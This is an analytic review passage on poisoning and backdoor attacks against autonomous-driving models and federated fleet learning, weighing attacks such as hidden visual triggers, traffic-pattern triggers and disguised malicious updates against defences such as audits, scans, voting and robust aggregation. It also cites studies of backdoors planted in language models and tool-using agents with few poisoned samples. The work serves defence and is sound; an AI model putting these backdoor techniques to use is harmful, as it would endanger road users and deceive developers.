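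Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) came closest to a road test in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They placed real traffic cones in front of two unmanned vehicles running poisoned lane-detection models, and one vehicle turned the wrong way and hit trees. However, they had added the cones to the training data by editing image files. No published road test appears to cover the whole sequence, in which someone plants an object in the street, cars record it, and a model retrained on the recordings then makes a mistake. Parsons and Li describe field validation as future work.

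### Searching a trained model for misleading cues

Driving models also pick up misleading cues by accident, and research on that problem may help against deliberate ones. *CausalVAD* (2026) retrains a driving model to rely less on the general context of a scene, and reports safer planning on several datasets. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, instead examine a finished model without retraining it. The researchers, from the Chinese carmaker Geely, remove one detected object at a time and measure how much the planned path changes. They then compare this influence with the object's physical relevance, which depends on its type, whether it is in the car's path and how soon the two could collide. In simplified form,

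suspicion = influence × (1 − relevance)

with both quantities between 0 and 1. In their synthetic test scenes, a roadside mailbox had an average influence of 0.84 and a relevance of 0.06, giving a suspicion of 0.79. A vehicle in or entering the lane had 0.76 and 0.78, giving 0.17. The method flags objects above 0.5, and never flags one whose relevance is 0.6 or more.

Guo and colleagues had built two false cues into the simulated planner, so that it braked for mailboxes everywhere and for billboards only in sunny weather. Their method found 89% of the cases where the planner relied on a false cue, and was correct in 95% of the cases it flagged. A rival method, which looks for cues whose influence varies between sunny, rainy and night scenes, found only 20%. It missed the mailbox because that cue had the same effect in all three. Similarly, a carmaker that compared towns to find planted billboards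 would miss those planted in every town, although it could detect them if they were planted in only one.

The team examined SparseDrive, a published driving model, on 81 frames of real driving. Relevant objects had on average 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones. But the most influential irrelevant object in a frame typically shifted the planned path about as much as an average relevant object did. Hiding the suspicious objects barely changed the standard measure of error, which is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. A carmaker that checks only that measure could therefore miss a false cue.

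CADET would not transfer directly to the billboard attack. A traffic light is outside the car's path and will not collide with it, so by CADET's measure the light is as irrelevant as the billboard. Engineers could check a traffic-light classifier more simply, because they already know which part of the image should determine its answer. They could blank out everything except the light in recorded images and see whether the classifier's answers change. No equally simple check exists for a network that steers, since almost anything in the scene might be a good reason to brake.

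## Hidden triggers planted in driving datasets

An attacker who can edit the training files can plant a trigger without building anything beside the road. A dishonest labelling contractor, or an intruder in the carmaker's storage, can choose a trigger and the model's response to it, then write both into the dataset. A carmaker that trains on a public dataset runs the same risk from whoever assembled it.

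### How training installs a backdoor

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the simplest method. The researchers put a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom-right corner of some training images and gave all of those images the same label, whatever they showed. They trained a model in the usual way, then tested it separately on ordinary images and on images with the square.

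Suppose an attacker does this to 1,000 pictures of traffic signs and labels them all "80". Training then reduces one sum:

total error = error on normal examples + error on poisoned examples

The network can reduce both parts together because they never conflict. It has to read the sign when there is no square and answer "80" when there is a square, and a large network has plenty of capacity to learn both rules.

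A toy model shows why ordinary test scores stay high. Let the score for "80" be

score = evidence from the sign + v × t

where t is 1 if the square is present and 0 if not, and v is a weight that the model learns. On an ordinary image t is 0, so v has no effect on the answer, however large it has become. For the same reason, ordinary images can't correct v during training. Each image changes v in proportion to t, which means that only the poisoned images change it at all.

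In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested a hidden trigger in a car-racing game. They trained a network to drive by imitating recordings of a skilled player, after adding a small red patch to 5% of the frames in which the player accelerated, or 2.31% of all frames. They left the recorded actions unchanged, which made this a clean-label attack. The network accelerated in about 96% of frames with the patch, compared with 31% for a network trained on clean data. Without the patch, it averaged 839 points a drive, compared with 841 for the clean network.

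The trigger's effect depended heavily on timing. When the researchers showed the patch at 100 random moments, the average score fell only from 833 to 795. When they showed it only at moments when the network was very sure of another action, such as turning into a sharp bend, the average fell to about −4,700. To pick those moments, they had to see the network's outputs during the drive. A tester who happened to try the right patch, but at random moments, might notice little wrong.

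### Graffiti and a question in Chinese

In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted a less conspicuous trigger in DriveVLM, a vision-language model that takes images and text together and gives written answers to questions about road scenes. They attacked two versions, with 235 million and 769 million parameters. The training data came from DriveLM-nuScenes, a research dataset of questions and answers about images from six cameras around a car.

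The trigger combines graffiti in the camera images with a question in Chinese. The attacker uses an image generator to add the graffiti to walls and barriers, avoiding vehicles and pedestrians, and translates the question from English. When both are present, the model is supposed to begin its answer with words the attacker chose.

At a poisoning rate of 2.5%, the attack succeeded 75% of the time on both versions, and no ordinary question triggered it. At 5%, it succeeded 85% of the time on the smaller version and 95% on the larger, and at 10% it always succeeded on both. A plain patch in the image, which the researchers tested for comparison, succeeded only 20% and 30% of the time at the lowest rate.

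These percentages probably rest on very few tests. Every success rate is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with a set of 20 triggered questions. If there were 20, a 75% success rate means 15 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The false-positive rates at 2.5% poisoning are consistent with a set of 195 ordinary questions. Zero false positives out of 195 is a good result, but it doesn't rule out a true rate of 1%, which would produce many strange answers across a large fleet.

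The researchers also trained models with each half of the trigger alone. At 2.5% poisoning, the success rates were:

| Trigger | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti and Chinese question | 75% | 75% |
| Chinese question only | 60% | 95% |
| Graffiti only | 10% | 5% |

The language of the question did nearly all the work, and on the larger model the graffiti got in its way. That makes the attack less practical than it first appears. A stranger can paint a wall, but has no obvious way to change the language in which a car's software questions its own model. The half of the trigger that an outsider controls is the half that barely works, at least at this poisoning rate. (At 10%, graffiti alone reached 65% on the smaller model and 20% on the larger.)

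The backdoor left the model's ordinary answers roughly unchanged, although Wang and colleagues stress that it improved them. On the smaller version, BLEU-1, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, rose from 62.0 to 64.3 at 2.5% poisoning, but two other measures, ROUGE-L and CIDEr, fell slightly on both versions. Either way, a carmaker would have little reason to be suspicious, especially as it would have no clean copy of the model to compare.

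The experiment used edited images rather than real graffiti, and the model only answered questions. Other researchers have tested backdoors in models that plan a car's movements.

### Triggers made of traffic

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the trigger is the way nearby cars move. For example, two cars might pass the victim at the same moment, one on each side, causing it to swerve left. The attacker leaves nothing in the street to find afterwards, and two cars overtaking look normal to a human driver.

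The attack targets offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of recorded drives. Each step of a drive carries a reward for good driving. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker works for an outside labelling company and can change the recorded actions and rewards. To produce the trigger, they use a formal language called temporal logic to specify where each attacking car must be and when. A rule might require a car to enter the space ahead of the victim between the third and fifth second. Software then simulates the cars, scores how well their paths satisfy the rules, and changes their speeds and starting positions until the score is positive.

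The first poisoned models were far too easy to set off. A single overtaking car was enough, because the models barely distinguished one passing car from two. The researchers therefore added near misses to the data, in which the traffic almost matched the trigger and the victim drove normally. In the easiest driving task, this cut the failure rate in near misses from 100% to zero. The data included as many near misses as poisoned drives, so an attacker has to plant roughly twice as much data as the 10% poisoning rate suggests.

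In the simulator MetaDrive, the poisoned model completed every easy drive without the trigger and none with it. In the hardest task, a careful tester might have noticed a problem, because the model failed to finish 33% of drives even without the trigger, compared with 18% for a clean model. The simulator also gave the model descriptions of the surrounding traffic directly, whereas a real car has to estimate other vehicles' positions from its sensors. Errors in those estimates could make it harder to distinguish a trigger from traffic that only resembles one.

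*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) describes an attack on a camera-based driving system that leaves the driving labels unchanged. In this system, a video world model uses four frames from the front camera to predict the next four, and a planner uses that prediction to choose the car's path. The researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames of recorded clips and left the last four unchanged. From these clips, the model learned to predict that such riders would disappear.

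The researchers poisoned 5% of 28,130 clips, or about 1,400. In 86.2% of tests with the rider visible in all four opening frames, the model predicted an empty road and the planner drove on when it should have slowed. The researchers had trained the planner only on clean data. A carmaker that audited every recorded steering and braking command would have found nothing, because the tampering was in the video. It could have found the tampering by checking whether people disappear between consecutive frames.

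### Damage without a trigger

Some attackers poison training data only to make the model work badly. Pooranian, Taheri and Martinelli (2025), in *LFD-IDS*, study a detector that a fleet operator trains in the cloud to tell normal sensor readings from manipulated ones. Vehicles send in tyre temperatures, tyre pressures and positions, and every vehicle receives the trained detector. The attacker flips some labels in the training data, marking manipulated readings as normal and normal ones as manipulated.

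On data from real vehicles, with simulated attacks added, the detector's accuracy fell from 99.96% to 67% when 30% of the labels were flipped, and to 51% when half were. The fall to 51% is expected, since labels carry no information about two classes when a random half of them are wrong. The 67% figure is more doubtful, because part of that fall may come from scoring the detector against flipped labels. Pooranian and colleagues report the same 67% for the training and test data, which is close to the 70% that even a perfect detector would score if 30% of the labels were wrong.

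The amount of poisoned data is also hard to reconcile with the attacker described, who can alter data only from a vehicle they control. Flipping 30% of a fleet's labels that way would require controlling about 30% of the fleet. An intruder in the cloud database could flip that many at once, but someone would soon notice an accuracy of 67%.

Less noticeable damage can come from data augmentation, which makes extra training examples from existing ones. Some researchers have suggested that augmentation cleans poisoned data, because a generator tends to reproduce whatever is most common in its input, and most of the input is unpoisoned. Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, tested this on 3D point clouds like those from lidar. They deleted half of the points from some objects of one class, kept the correct labels, and trained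 one classifier directly on the objects and another on objects from a generator trained on them.

The generator made the attack more harmful. With 40% of the class poisoned, the attack made the first classifier miss an additional 5.8% of the test objects and the second an additional 17.6%. Only half of the test objects belonged to the poisoned class, so the second classifier missed about a third of that class because of the attack. With 10% poisoned, the additional misses were 1.2% and 6.4% of all test objects.

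The objects came from ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed shapes, rather than from lidar recordings of streets. Lazrag and colleagues tested only one kind of generator, so the result provides little evidence about simpler methods such as rotating or mirroring a scene. It is still evidence against the assumption that a carmaker can make a poisoned dataset safe by generating new data.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

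Nearly all of these experiments report a poisoning rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned. If an attack's success depends on that rate, a large fleet is well protected by its size, because poisoning 2.5% of a million clips takes 25,000 clips. Tesla's patent gives the example of a filter that accepts one clip per car every 30 minutes. Under that limit, a single malicious car would need 12,500 hours of driving, or 17 months without a stop, to supply them all. If a few hundred clips are enough regardless of the dataset's size, the same car could supply 250 in 125 hours, which is a few months of commuting.

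For language models, the number of poisoned samples seems to matter more than their share of the training data. The largest test of this so far is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

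In these tests, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, these documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Using 100 documents did not work. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

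*SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents that use software tools, reached the same conclusion but found a different threshold. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The threshold evidently depends on the model and the task, so the figure of 250 can't be assumed to apply to cars.

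The toy model above behaves similarly. Only poisoned images change v, so adding clean images does not reverse their effect. Souly and colleagues suggest something close to this for real networks, that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

No published study appears to have run the equivalent experiment on a driving model, which would keep, say, 1,000 poisoned clips fixed while the clean data grew from 30,000 clips to several million. The existing studies vary the poisoning rate within a dataset of constant size, so the number and share of poisoned examples rise together and their effects can't be separated. This applies to the 1,400 clips in *BadDreamer*. It also applies to *CIS-BA* (2025), in which an object detector's trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead and attack success levelled off once the poisoning rate passed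 0.9%, and to *BackdoorVLM* (2025), in which image triggers that had worked poorly at 1% became reliable at about 5%.

Driving data may well behave differently from text, where a trigger phrase can be a string that hardly ever occurs in clean examples. Delivery riders with yellow helmets are common in some cities, and they do not vanish in clean clips. If a fleet uploads 50,000 clean clips of such riders, an attacker's 1,400 make up less than 3% of the training clips that show them, and the clean clips contradict what the attacker's clips teach. More data would then help, because it would include more riders. An attacker could avoid this problem by choosing a trigger that the fleet's cars rarely film. Rarity also helps the attacker in another way. *RPP* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned examples, found that when some classes had far fewer examples than others, poisoning 0.3% of the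 data was enough for a success rate above 95%.

The complexity of the behaviour may also matter. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make robot arms carry out a whole task of the attacker's choosing, such as fetching a cup when the instruction was to fetch a bowl. They poisoned 1% of the demonstrations, or five out of 500. At this rate, their method succeeded 86.4% of the time in one set of tasks, compared with 14.8% for the best earlier method. But they had also adjusted the trigger's appearance to suit the model, and they controlled the training, storing what the model learned from clean and poisoned examples in separate sets of weights before merging them. An attacker who had broken into the training servers could do the same, and would need very little poisoned data, but one who could only slip clips into a dataset could not.

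A carmaker therefore can't assume that a huge dataset would make an attack ineffective, though it also has no evidence that 250 poisoned clips would be enough for an attack to succeed.

### Cleaning the data

**Label audits** work best against the crudest attacks, in which a picture of a 30 km/h sign is labelled "80". Even then, reviewers may find poisoned clips without recognising an attack. If 250 of a million clips are poisoned and reviewers check a random 1%, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one, but will probably find only two or three. If 1% of the honest labels are wrong, they will also find about 100 ordinary mistakes, with nothing to distinguish them from the deliberate ones. Label audits don't help against a clean-label attack, such as the one in the racing game, because the poisoned clips are labelled correctly.

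**Provenance records** help detect tampering after a clip is recorded. If each car signs a fingerprint of every clip, and each later step adds a signed entry recording who did what, a clip with a delivery rider inserted later won't match the records. The records have to allow for legitimate changes, such as compression or blurring faces, so they are only as trustworthy as the systems that make those changes. They don't help against a staged scene or a car whose software the attacker controls. If a labelling company turns out to have been dishonest, the carmaker can use the records to find everything that company handled, remove it and retrain the model.

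**Outlier removal** looks for examples that differ from the rest. Pooranian and colleagues used a version of it to repair their detector. The k-means algorithm sorted the readings into two clusters, and readings close to the centre of a cluster received that cluster's label in place of their own. After retraining, accuracy was back above 99.8%. The method suited this problem unusually well because the simulated attacks were far outside the normal range and so formed their own cluster. Road scenes do not fall into two such groups. Carmakers also collect fleet data to find unusual scenes, so a filter that discards outliers will remove useful examples, such as a bicycle on the front of a bus, along with the poisoned ones.

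Chen and colleagues tried two other defences against their overtaking-car trigger. Smoothing the recorded paths reduced failures from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the backdoor made the car brake, but had no effect when it made the car turn left. They also limited how far any single example could change the model and added random noise to each change, but the car still crashed every time. Their explanation is that the poisoned drives did not change the model unusually strongly, so the limit had nothing abnormal to catch.

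*RPP* mathematically guarantees detection of a poisoned image only if the trigger changes the image by more than a calculated amount. The paper reports that attacks with smaller triggers often failed, and argues that no defence is needed once the success rate drops below 50%. That threshold may be reasonable for sorting photographs, but a hidden command that works 40% of the time would be intolerable in a car.

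### Scanning the finished model

A backdoor scan examines the trained model rather than the data. A common type searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give one particular answer to almost any image. Making a clean model read every sign as "80" takes a large change to the image. If a tiny square in one corner is enough, the model probably has a backdoor.

Such a scan finds only the kind of trigger it searches for. A search for small patches will miss triggers such as two cars overtaking at once, a person under an umbrella or a change of language. Chen and colleagues rejected most existing defences for their attack because those defences assume a trigger that stays still. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on robots and vehicles, lists backdoors in perception, planning and physical action, so a clean result for the object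 detector does not rule out a backdoor in the planner.

Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor that no scan has found. Souly and colleagues found that this happened slowly in their language models, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Carmakers retrain often, but they usually add new clips to the old collection, so the model trains on the poisoned clips again each time.

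### Voting among separately trained models

One defence guarantees a limit on the influence of each poisoned example without having to detect it. The carmaker divides its data into 50 slices, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Each poisoned example is in only one slice, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 35 models read a sign as 30 km/h, 12 read it as 80 and three give other answers. The worst thing a poisoned example can do is move a vote from 30 to 80, which narrows the lead by two. After 11 such examples, each in a different slice, the vote is 24 to 23 and the answer is still right. A twelfth makes it 23 to 24. In general, if the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result is safe against

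(a − b − 1) ÷ 2

poisoned examples, rounded down. Here that is (35 − 12 − 1) ÷ 2 = 11. The assignment to slices must depend only on the example itself, for instance on a fingerprint of the file, or an attacker could shift honest examples from one slice to another by adding new ones.

This guarantee is very small for fleet data. Even if all 50 models agree, it covers only 24 poisoned examples, or 0.0024% of a million clips. A guarantee against 250 poisoned examples would need at least 501 models in complete agreement, each trained on about 2,000 clips. A guarantee against 25,000 would need at least 50,001 models, each trained on about 20 clips, which is too few to train a network to drive.

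The real protection could be much better than the guarantee, which assumes that a single poisoned clip is enough to compromise a model. If it takes a few hundred, then 250 poisoned clips spread over 50 slices would leave about five in each, too few to create a backdoor in any of the models. The attacker would have to plant about 12,500 clips to put 250 in every slice. This is speculation for driving models, since it depends on the experiment that nobody has run.

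A carmaker could also put all of each car's clips into the same slice. The guarantee would then be in terms of cars instead of clips, because a hacked car could change only one vote, however many clips it uploaded. But the guarantee would hold for at most 24 hacked cars, in a fleet that may have a million.

Voting also takes a lot of computation, because a car would have to run 50 networks at once. The carmaker could instead distil them into a single model, but the guarantee would not automatically apply to it. Steering angles cannot be counted like votes, so the system would need to take the median of the 50 answers. The scheme also assumes that poisoned data arrives one clip or one car at a time. If one automatic system labels every slice of the training data, an attacker who corrupts it can affect all 50 models at once.

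## Poisoned updates from cars that train locally

Label audits, provenance records and voting among separately trained models all require the carmaker to hold the training data. In federated learning, each car keeps its recordings, trains the model on them and sends back only the changed model. Researchers propose this mainly to protect drivers' privacy and to avoid uploading huge amounts of video. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) reports that Toyota and Ford have explored it for tasks such as object detection and turn-signal prediction. Tesla, Rivian and Volkswagen upload recordings instead. Published attacks on federated driving models appear to have run only in simulation.

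### One round of training

The server starts a round by choosing some of the cars and sending them the current model. Each car trains it briefly on its own data and returns its version. The server then averages the versions, usually giving more weight to cars with more data:

new model = (n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂ + … + nₖθₖ) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Here θ₁ is the list of weights in the first car's version, n₁ is the number of examples that car trained on, and k is the number of cars in the round. A car's update is the difference between its version and the model it received. After tens or hundreds of rounds, the whole fleet receives the resulting model.

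When cars train locally, the cloud holds no street images for an intruder to steal or for a labelling contractor or cloud administrator to alter. A break-in therefore does less damage, but the server is still worth attacking because it holds the model and can replace it.

When cars train locally, the carmaker can no longer inspect the training data. An update may consist of millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them whether the car trained on pictures of wet roads labelled "dry". An attacker who controls the car's software doesn't need mislabelled pictures, because the car can send any numbers. Suppose nine cars return 0.5 for a certain weight and the attacker, who controls a tenth, wants the average to be 0.2. The tenth car returns −2.5, since (9 × 0.5 − 2.5) ÷ 10 = 0.2. Researchers call this model poisoning, to distinguish it from data poisoning, in which the car's software correctly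 computes the update from corrupted data.

The attacker can also lie about n, the number of examples a car has. If a car reports ten times its real number, it gets ten times the weight. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026), a defence for models that classify road surfaces, therefore gives every car the same weight.

### Two attacks on path prediction

Garg and colleagues attacked a model that predicts a car's path, as 17 points in space, from one camera image. The task suits federated learning because it needs no annotators. The correct answer is the path the car then drove, which its positioning sensors recorded. The images came from the Zenseact Open Dataset, collected over two years in 14 European countries.

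The researchers simulated 40 cars, four of them malicious, and trained for 30 rounds. Each car received 60 new images per round, because the researchers assumed a real car would have to delete old recordings to make room. They distributed the images at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, since one car's recordings normally resemble each other.

The server chose 10 of the 40 cars in each round. A round has no attacker only if all four malicious cars are among the 30 that the server leaves out, and the probability of that is

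30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

So about 70% of rounds, or 21 out of 30, included at least one attacker. About a quarter included two or more.

The first attack, FLStealth, tries to ruin the model without sending an update that looks unusual. The malicious car first trains an honest version on its real data. It then trains a second version to minimise

−κ × (prediction error) + (distance from the honest version)

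where the distance is the mean squared difference between the two sets of weights. The minus sign rewards the second version for predicting badly, and the distance term penalises it for looking different. The constant κ sets the balance. Garg and colleagues used a value of one billionth, because the distance between two versions is tiny compared with the prediction error.

The second attack, the Off-Track Attack, installs a backdoor. Each malicious car adds a red square, a tenth of the image's height, at a random position in 30% of its images. For those images, it also bends the last five points of the correct path to the right. It trains normally on the rest. A tenth of the cars do this, so about 3% of all training images contain the square. Poisoning a larger share of the images made the malicious updates easier to spot, and the model did not learn the trigger when the share was smaller.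 A square in the centre of the image worked best, but the researchers rejected that position because an attacker would have to place the square on the road ahead.

### Rules that limit unusual updates

A server can replace the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of suspicious updates, which researchers call robust aggregation.

With **trimmed mean**, the server sorts the values it receives for each weight, drops a fixed number from each end and averages the rest. Suppose five honest cars return 0.47, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.53 for one weight, and two attackers return −9. Dropping two values from each end leaves 0.47, 0.49 and 0.50, which average about 0.49. If a third attacker replaces the car that returned 0.47, one −9 remains after trimming and the average falls to −2.67. Dropping three from each end would fix this by leaving only the middle value, 0.49. If four of the seven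 cars are attackers, the middle value is also −9, so trimming more values cannot help.

**Krum** compares whole updates. If there are n updates and the server expects m attackers, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total. A variant called Multi-Krum selects several updates this way and averages them. Krum's mathematical guarantee requires n to be greater than 2m + 2, so a round of ten cars can tolerate at most three attackers. Beyond that limit, attackers who all send the same update may get it selected, because the distance between identical updates is zero.

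**Loss-based rejection** uses labelled images held on the server. In what Garg and colleagues call Loss Defense, the server tests each car's model on these images and discards the worst. In another version, LFR, it tests the averaged model without each update in turn and discards the updates whose removal helps most. Their own proposal, LossFusion, runs both and keeps whichever result has the lower error. These checks don't compare cars with one another, so in principle they can work without an honest majority, but the server still needs an estimate of how many updates to discard. It also needs images that represent the roads its cars use, so some data must still be collected centrally.

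Robust aggregation can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. Honest updates differ because cars drive on different roads, and Krum discards all but one update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports a test on small photographs in which accuracy without any attack was 86.6% with plain averaging, 46.9% with Krum, and 86.2% with Multi-Krum, which keeps more of the updates.

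### What the defences stopped

Garg and colleagues ran every combination of attack and defence ten times and measured the average prediction error over the last ten rounds. They gave the defences the number of malicious cars among the 40, which a real server would not have.

| Aggregation rule | Error without an attack | Error under FLStealth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.11 | 342 billion |
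| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 3.3 million |
| LFR | 3.06 | 42.5 |
| Krum | 3.56 | 5.42 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.46 | 4.69 |
| Loss Defense | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| LossFusion | 2.99 | 3.09 |

Staying close to an honest update helped the attacker. A cruder attack, which also trained the model to predict badly but did not disguise its update, raised the error to only 7.6 under trimmed mean and had no effect under Krum. Loss Defense stopped FLStealth because it measures how badly a model predicts, which the attack cannot hide.

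LFR uses the same server-held images and still failed. Garg and colleagues traced this to rare rounds with at least two attackers whose updates partly cancelled out. Suppose eight honest cars leave a weight at its ideal value of 0, while two attackers send +6 and −6. The average is 0. Without the +6, it would be −6 ÷ 9, or about −0.67, so LFR keeps that update. It keeps the −6 for the same reason and discards updates from four honest cars instead, which raises the attackers' share of the average from two in ten to two in six.

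Loss Defense did not help against another attack, which shuffles rows of weights within the network, aiming to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Each malicious model then looks fine when tested alone, but averaging it with the others combines weights that have different functions. Under this attack, the error was 4.44 with Loss Defense, 4.40 with no defence and 3.01 with LossFusion.

An error in the billions would be obvious in any test before release, so FLStealth in this form could waste a carmaker's training effort but would be unlikely to put a dangerous model on the road. A smaller κ would do subtler damage and might pass Loss Defense too, as Garg and colleagues note, but it would weaken the attack.

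The Off-Track Attack is more worrying for drivers because the model works normally until the square appears. The next table compares the model's error on ordinary images with its error on the same images after the researchers added the square. It also includes two more defences. FLTrust compares each update with one computed on the server's own data, and PCA Defense looks for outliers in a compressed form of the updates.

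| Aggregation rule | Ordinary images | Images with the square | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.19 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
| LFR | 2.92 | 3.31 | 0.39 |
| FLTrust | 3.01 | 3.40 | 0.39 |
| PCA Defense | 3.27 | 3.48 | 0.21 |
| LossFusion | 3.08 | 3.28 | 0.20 |
| Loss Defense | 2.99 | 3.18 | 0.19 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.24 | 3.30 | 0.06 |

(The paper prints a gap of 0.33 for LFR, but its own figures give 0.39.)

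These gaps are small. The error on ordinary images varies by 0.35 between rules, about as much as the trigger adds. Averaging hides some of the effect because the attack alters only five of the 17 points. If those five account for the whole gap of 0.33, the error on each rises by about 1.1. But Garg and colleagues don't report how an unpoisoned model responds to the square, so some of the gap may come from the square covering part of the image.

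They therefore rely partly on inspecting the predictions. Multi-Krum has the smallest gap, but they report that its predicted paths still followed the trigger. They also photographed a person on a road in Singapore holding up the pattern on a computer screen, then edited the person out for comparison. A model trained with LossFusion predicted a reasonable path for the edited picture, but for the original it predicted a right turn, away from the intended direction. This is good evidence that the backdoor can work outside the training images, though it comes from only one photograph.

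The paper contradicts itself on whether loss checks help. Its results section describes Loss Defense and LossFusion as effective against the Off-Track Attack, but its discussion calls loss-based defences unsuccessful and concludes that the attack evaded them all. The figures fall between these two claims, since each check cut the gap by about 40% but neither closed it. A loss check can hardly do more, because the server's test images have no red squares.

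### How many cars an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues, who include researchers at Google, argue that experiments with 10% or more malicious participants are a poor guide to real systems. They estimate that an attacker could realistically poison the data on up to 0.1% of devices and take over the software on up to 0.01%. For a phone keyboard with a billion installations, an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach 25%. They point out that someone who controlled that many phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

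Their experiments used up to 34,000 simulated participants, with 25 to 50 selected per round. If 0.01% are malicious and the server selects 50, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker, compared with 70% of rounds in Garg and colleagues' set-up. At realistic shares of malicious participants, robust rules limited the loss of accuracy to about one percentage point. A simple rule, in which the server scales down any update that exceeds a maximum size, worked as well as the elaborate ones. Under this rule, the car that sent −2.5 in the earlier example would have had far less influence.

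The results for plain averaging are harder to interpret. The paper's introduction reports that accuracy on a handwriting dataset fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of participants poisoned their data, and to 73.4% when 0.01% sent malicious updates. A later section puts the two losses at about 5 and 2 points. The researchers also scored each attack by the model's best accuracy in any round, so a model that trained well and was then ruined by a single huge update would still score highly. This scoring is reasonable only if the operator notices the damage and returns to the earlier version.

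The argument also covers only attacks that make the model worse in general. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. Their argument therefore gives a carmaker good reason to worry less about FLStealth, but not about the Off-Track Attack.

Their estimates come from phones, and cars could be harder or easier to compromise. In a fleet of 1.3 million, like Tesla's, Garg and colleagues' 10% would be 130,000 cars, while 0.01% would be 130. Buying even 130 cars would be expensive, since each costs far more than the roughly $25 that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for a phone. But cars of one model run the same software, so an attacker with a flaw that works remotely would not have to buy them. Shejwalkar and colleagues respond to such scenarios by arguing that someone who could reach a tenth of all devices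 could probably control the server as well, and would not need to poison updates.

The size of the training group matters as much as the size of the fleet. If a group of 1,500 vehicles, like the one that supplied data to CARIAD and Bosch, used federated learning and the server selected 50 cars per round, a malicious car would take part in one round in 30 on average. Over 500 rounds, it would have about 17 chances to insert a backdoor.

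### When the server covers one street

Some designs do the averaging in roadside units, which communicate only with cars in range, so an attacker's share of the cars on that street matters much more than their share of the whole fleet, as with the fake traffic jams on Waze. In *Cybersecurity Threats in Connected and Automated Vehicles based Federated Learning Systems*, Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq (2021) simulated this for downtown Toronto, where cars trained a model to predict traffic speeds. The roadside unit used at most ten cars per round. In one attack, a car kept driving through the area and sent random weights each time. In the other, a car posed as many cars and could wait until training was almost complete before sending all its false updates together. Al Mallah and colleagues report that the attacks slowed training and made the model less accurate.

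Robust aggregation offers little protection here, because one car may hold ten identities. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) proposes Krum and a median rule for training a fleet-wide attack detector, and lists the need for an honest majority as a remaining risk. The paper presents a design but no experiments.

Tracking each car over time can supplement comparing cars within a single round. *Defense via Behavior Attestation against Attacks in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Badu-Marfo, Al Mallah and Farooq, 2024) describes a defence that checks whether a car's model moves closer to the shared one, whether its successive updates resemble each other, and whether its error on a small test set falls. A car that sends random numbers should fail all three checks, but an Off-Track attacker would probably pass because it trains on mostly honest data. The simulation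 had only five participants, too few to show how well the defence would work across a varied fleet.

### Wet roads labelled dry

The road-surface study by Liu and Papadimitratos tests a data-poisoning attack that needs very little skill. Malicious cars keep their real pictures and change one label to a less dangerous one, such as "water" to "dry" or "severely uneven" to "smooth". A car that trusts the resulting model may take a flooded bend too fast.

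The researchers used real road photographs to simulate 100 cars, 30 of them malicious, and selected 20 of the 100 in each round. They tested six networks on three tasks. When the cars' updates were combined by plain averaging, the share of dangerous surfaces that the models recognised fell by an average of 43 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell by less than 10. A carmaker that looked only at overall accuracy would therefore underestimate the danger.

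Krum sometimes performed worse than plain averaging. In one test, the model mistook water for a dry road 69% of the time with Krum, compared with 33% with plain averaging. This may be because the cars had different mixtures of road surfaces, so a legitimate update could easily look unusual. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports problems with robust rules in reinforcement learning, where an attacker can exploit the continuous training.

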